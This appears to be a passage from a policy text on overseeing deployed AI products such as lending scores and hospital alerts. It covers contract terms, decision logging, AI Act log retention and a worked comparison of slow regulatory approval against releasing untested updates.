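- which outcomes the deployer sends back, how often and with what protection for privacy
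- how quickly each side must report and investigate a serious fault
- who can pause the product, and who pays for the fallback in the meantime

The small lender's contract with its credit bureau requires 60 days' notice of changes. The notice is useful only if it reaches someone who knows which scores depend on the data, so the contract should name a role or a shared mailbox as the recipient instead of an employee who may leave.

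For each decision, the log should record the time, the inputs as the product received them, the versions of the model and threshold, the output, what the staff did and, eventually, the outcome. For each update, it should record the reason, the test results (including failed attempts), who approved the change and how to reverse it. The team needs the inputs to distinguish a broken data feed from a faulty model, and it needs the staff's actions to tell whether a patient survived because a doctor acted on the prediction or whether the prediction was wrong.

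The AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If a lender waits 18 months for outcomes but keeps its logs for only six, it will delete each prediction a year before it can check it. The lender should keep the records it needs until it has reviewed the outcomes, and restrict access to them because they contain personal data.

### Slow approval or untested changes

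Critics of approval argue that it delays necessary repairs. Suppose a fault in a hospital alert harms two patients a week, and reviewing the repair takes 13 weeks. Waiting for the review harms 26 patients, and releasing a working repair immediately would prevent that harm. But if the repair contains a new fault that harms ten patients a week, and the hospital notices after eight weeks and returns to the old version for the other five, immediate release harms 90 patients. Assume the review would catch the new fault, and a sound repair would be ready after 13 weeks either way. Immediate release then harms fewer patients on average only if the chance of a new fault is below 26/90, or about 29%.

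If the hospital notices the new fault within two weeks, the harm falls to 42 patients and the limit rises to 62%. The case for quick release therefore depends heavily on monitoring and a working rollback. A good fallback also weakens the case against waiting for approval, because the hospital can stop using the alert in the meantime.

The opposite objection is that advance permission lets untested changes through. It is weakest against FDA's change plans, because every update must pass a test the agency has already reviewed. But a manufacturer could still get a bad update through by luck. If it tries ten unacceptable versions and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Recording every attempt and using fresh test data would make this easier to detect and prevent. The objection is stronger where a company writes its own plan, runs its own tests and faces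 no outside review.

Advance permission seems right for changes whose risks a test can measure, such as recalibration within fixed limits or retraining for the same patients. New uses and unfamiliar kinds of input need a separate review, because the old tests may miss their main risks. The banks' approach to emergencies is worth copying. While a regulator reviews the evidence for an urgent repair, it could let the manufacturer release the repair to a few hospitals for 30 days, with daily checks and automatic expiry.
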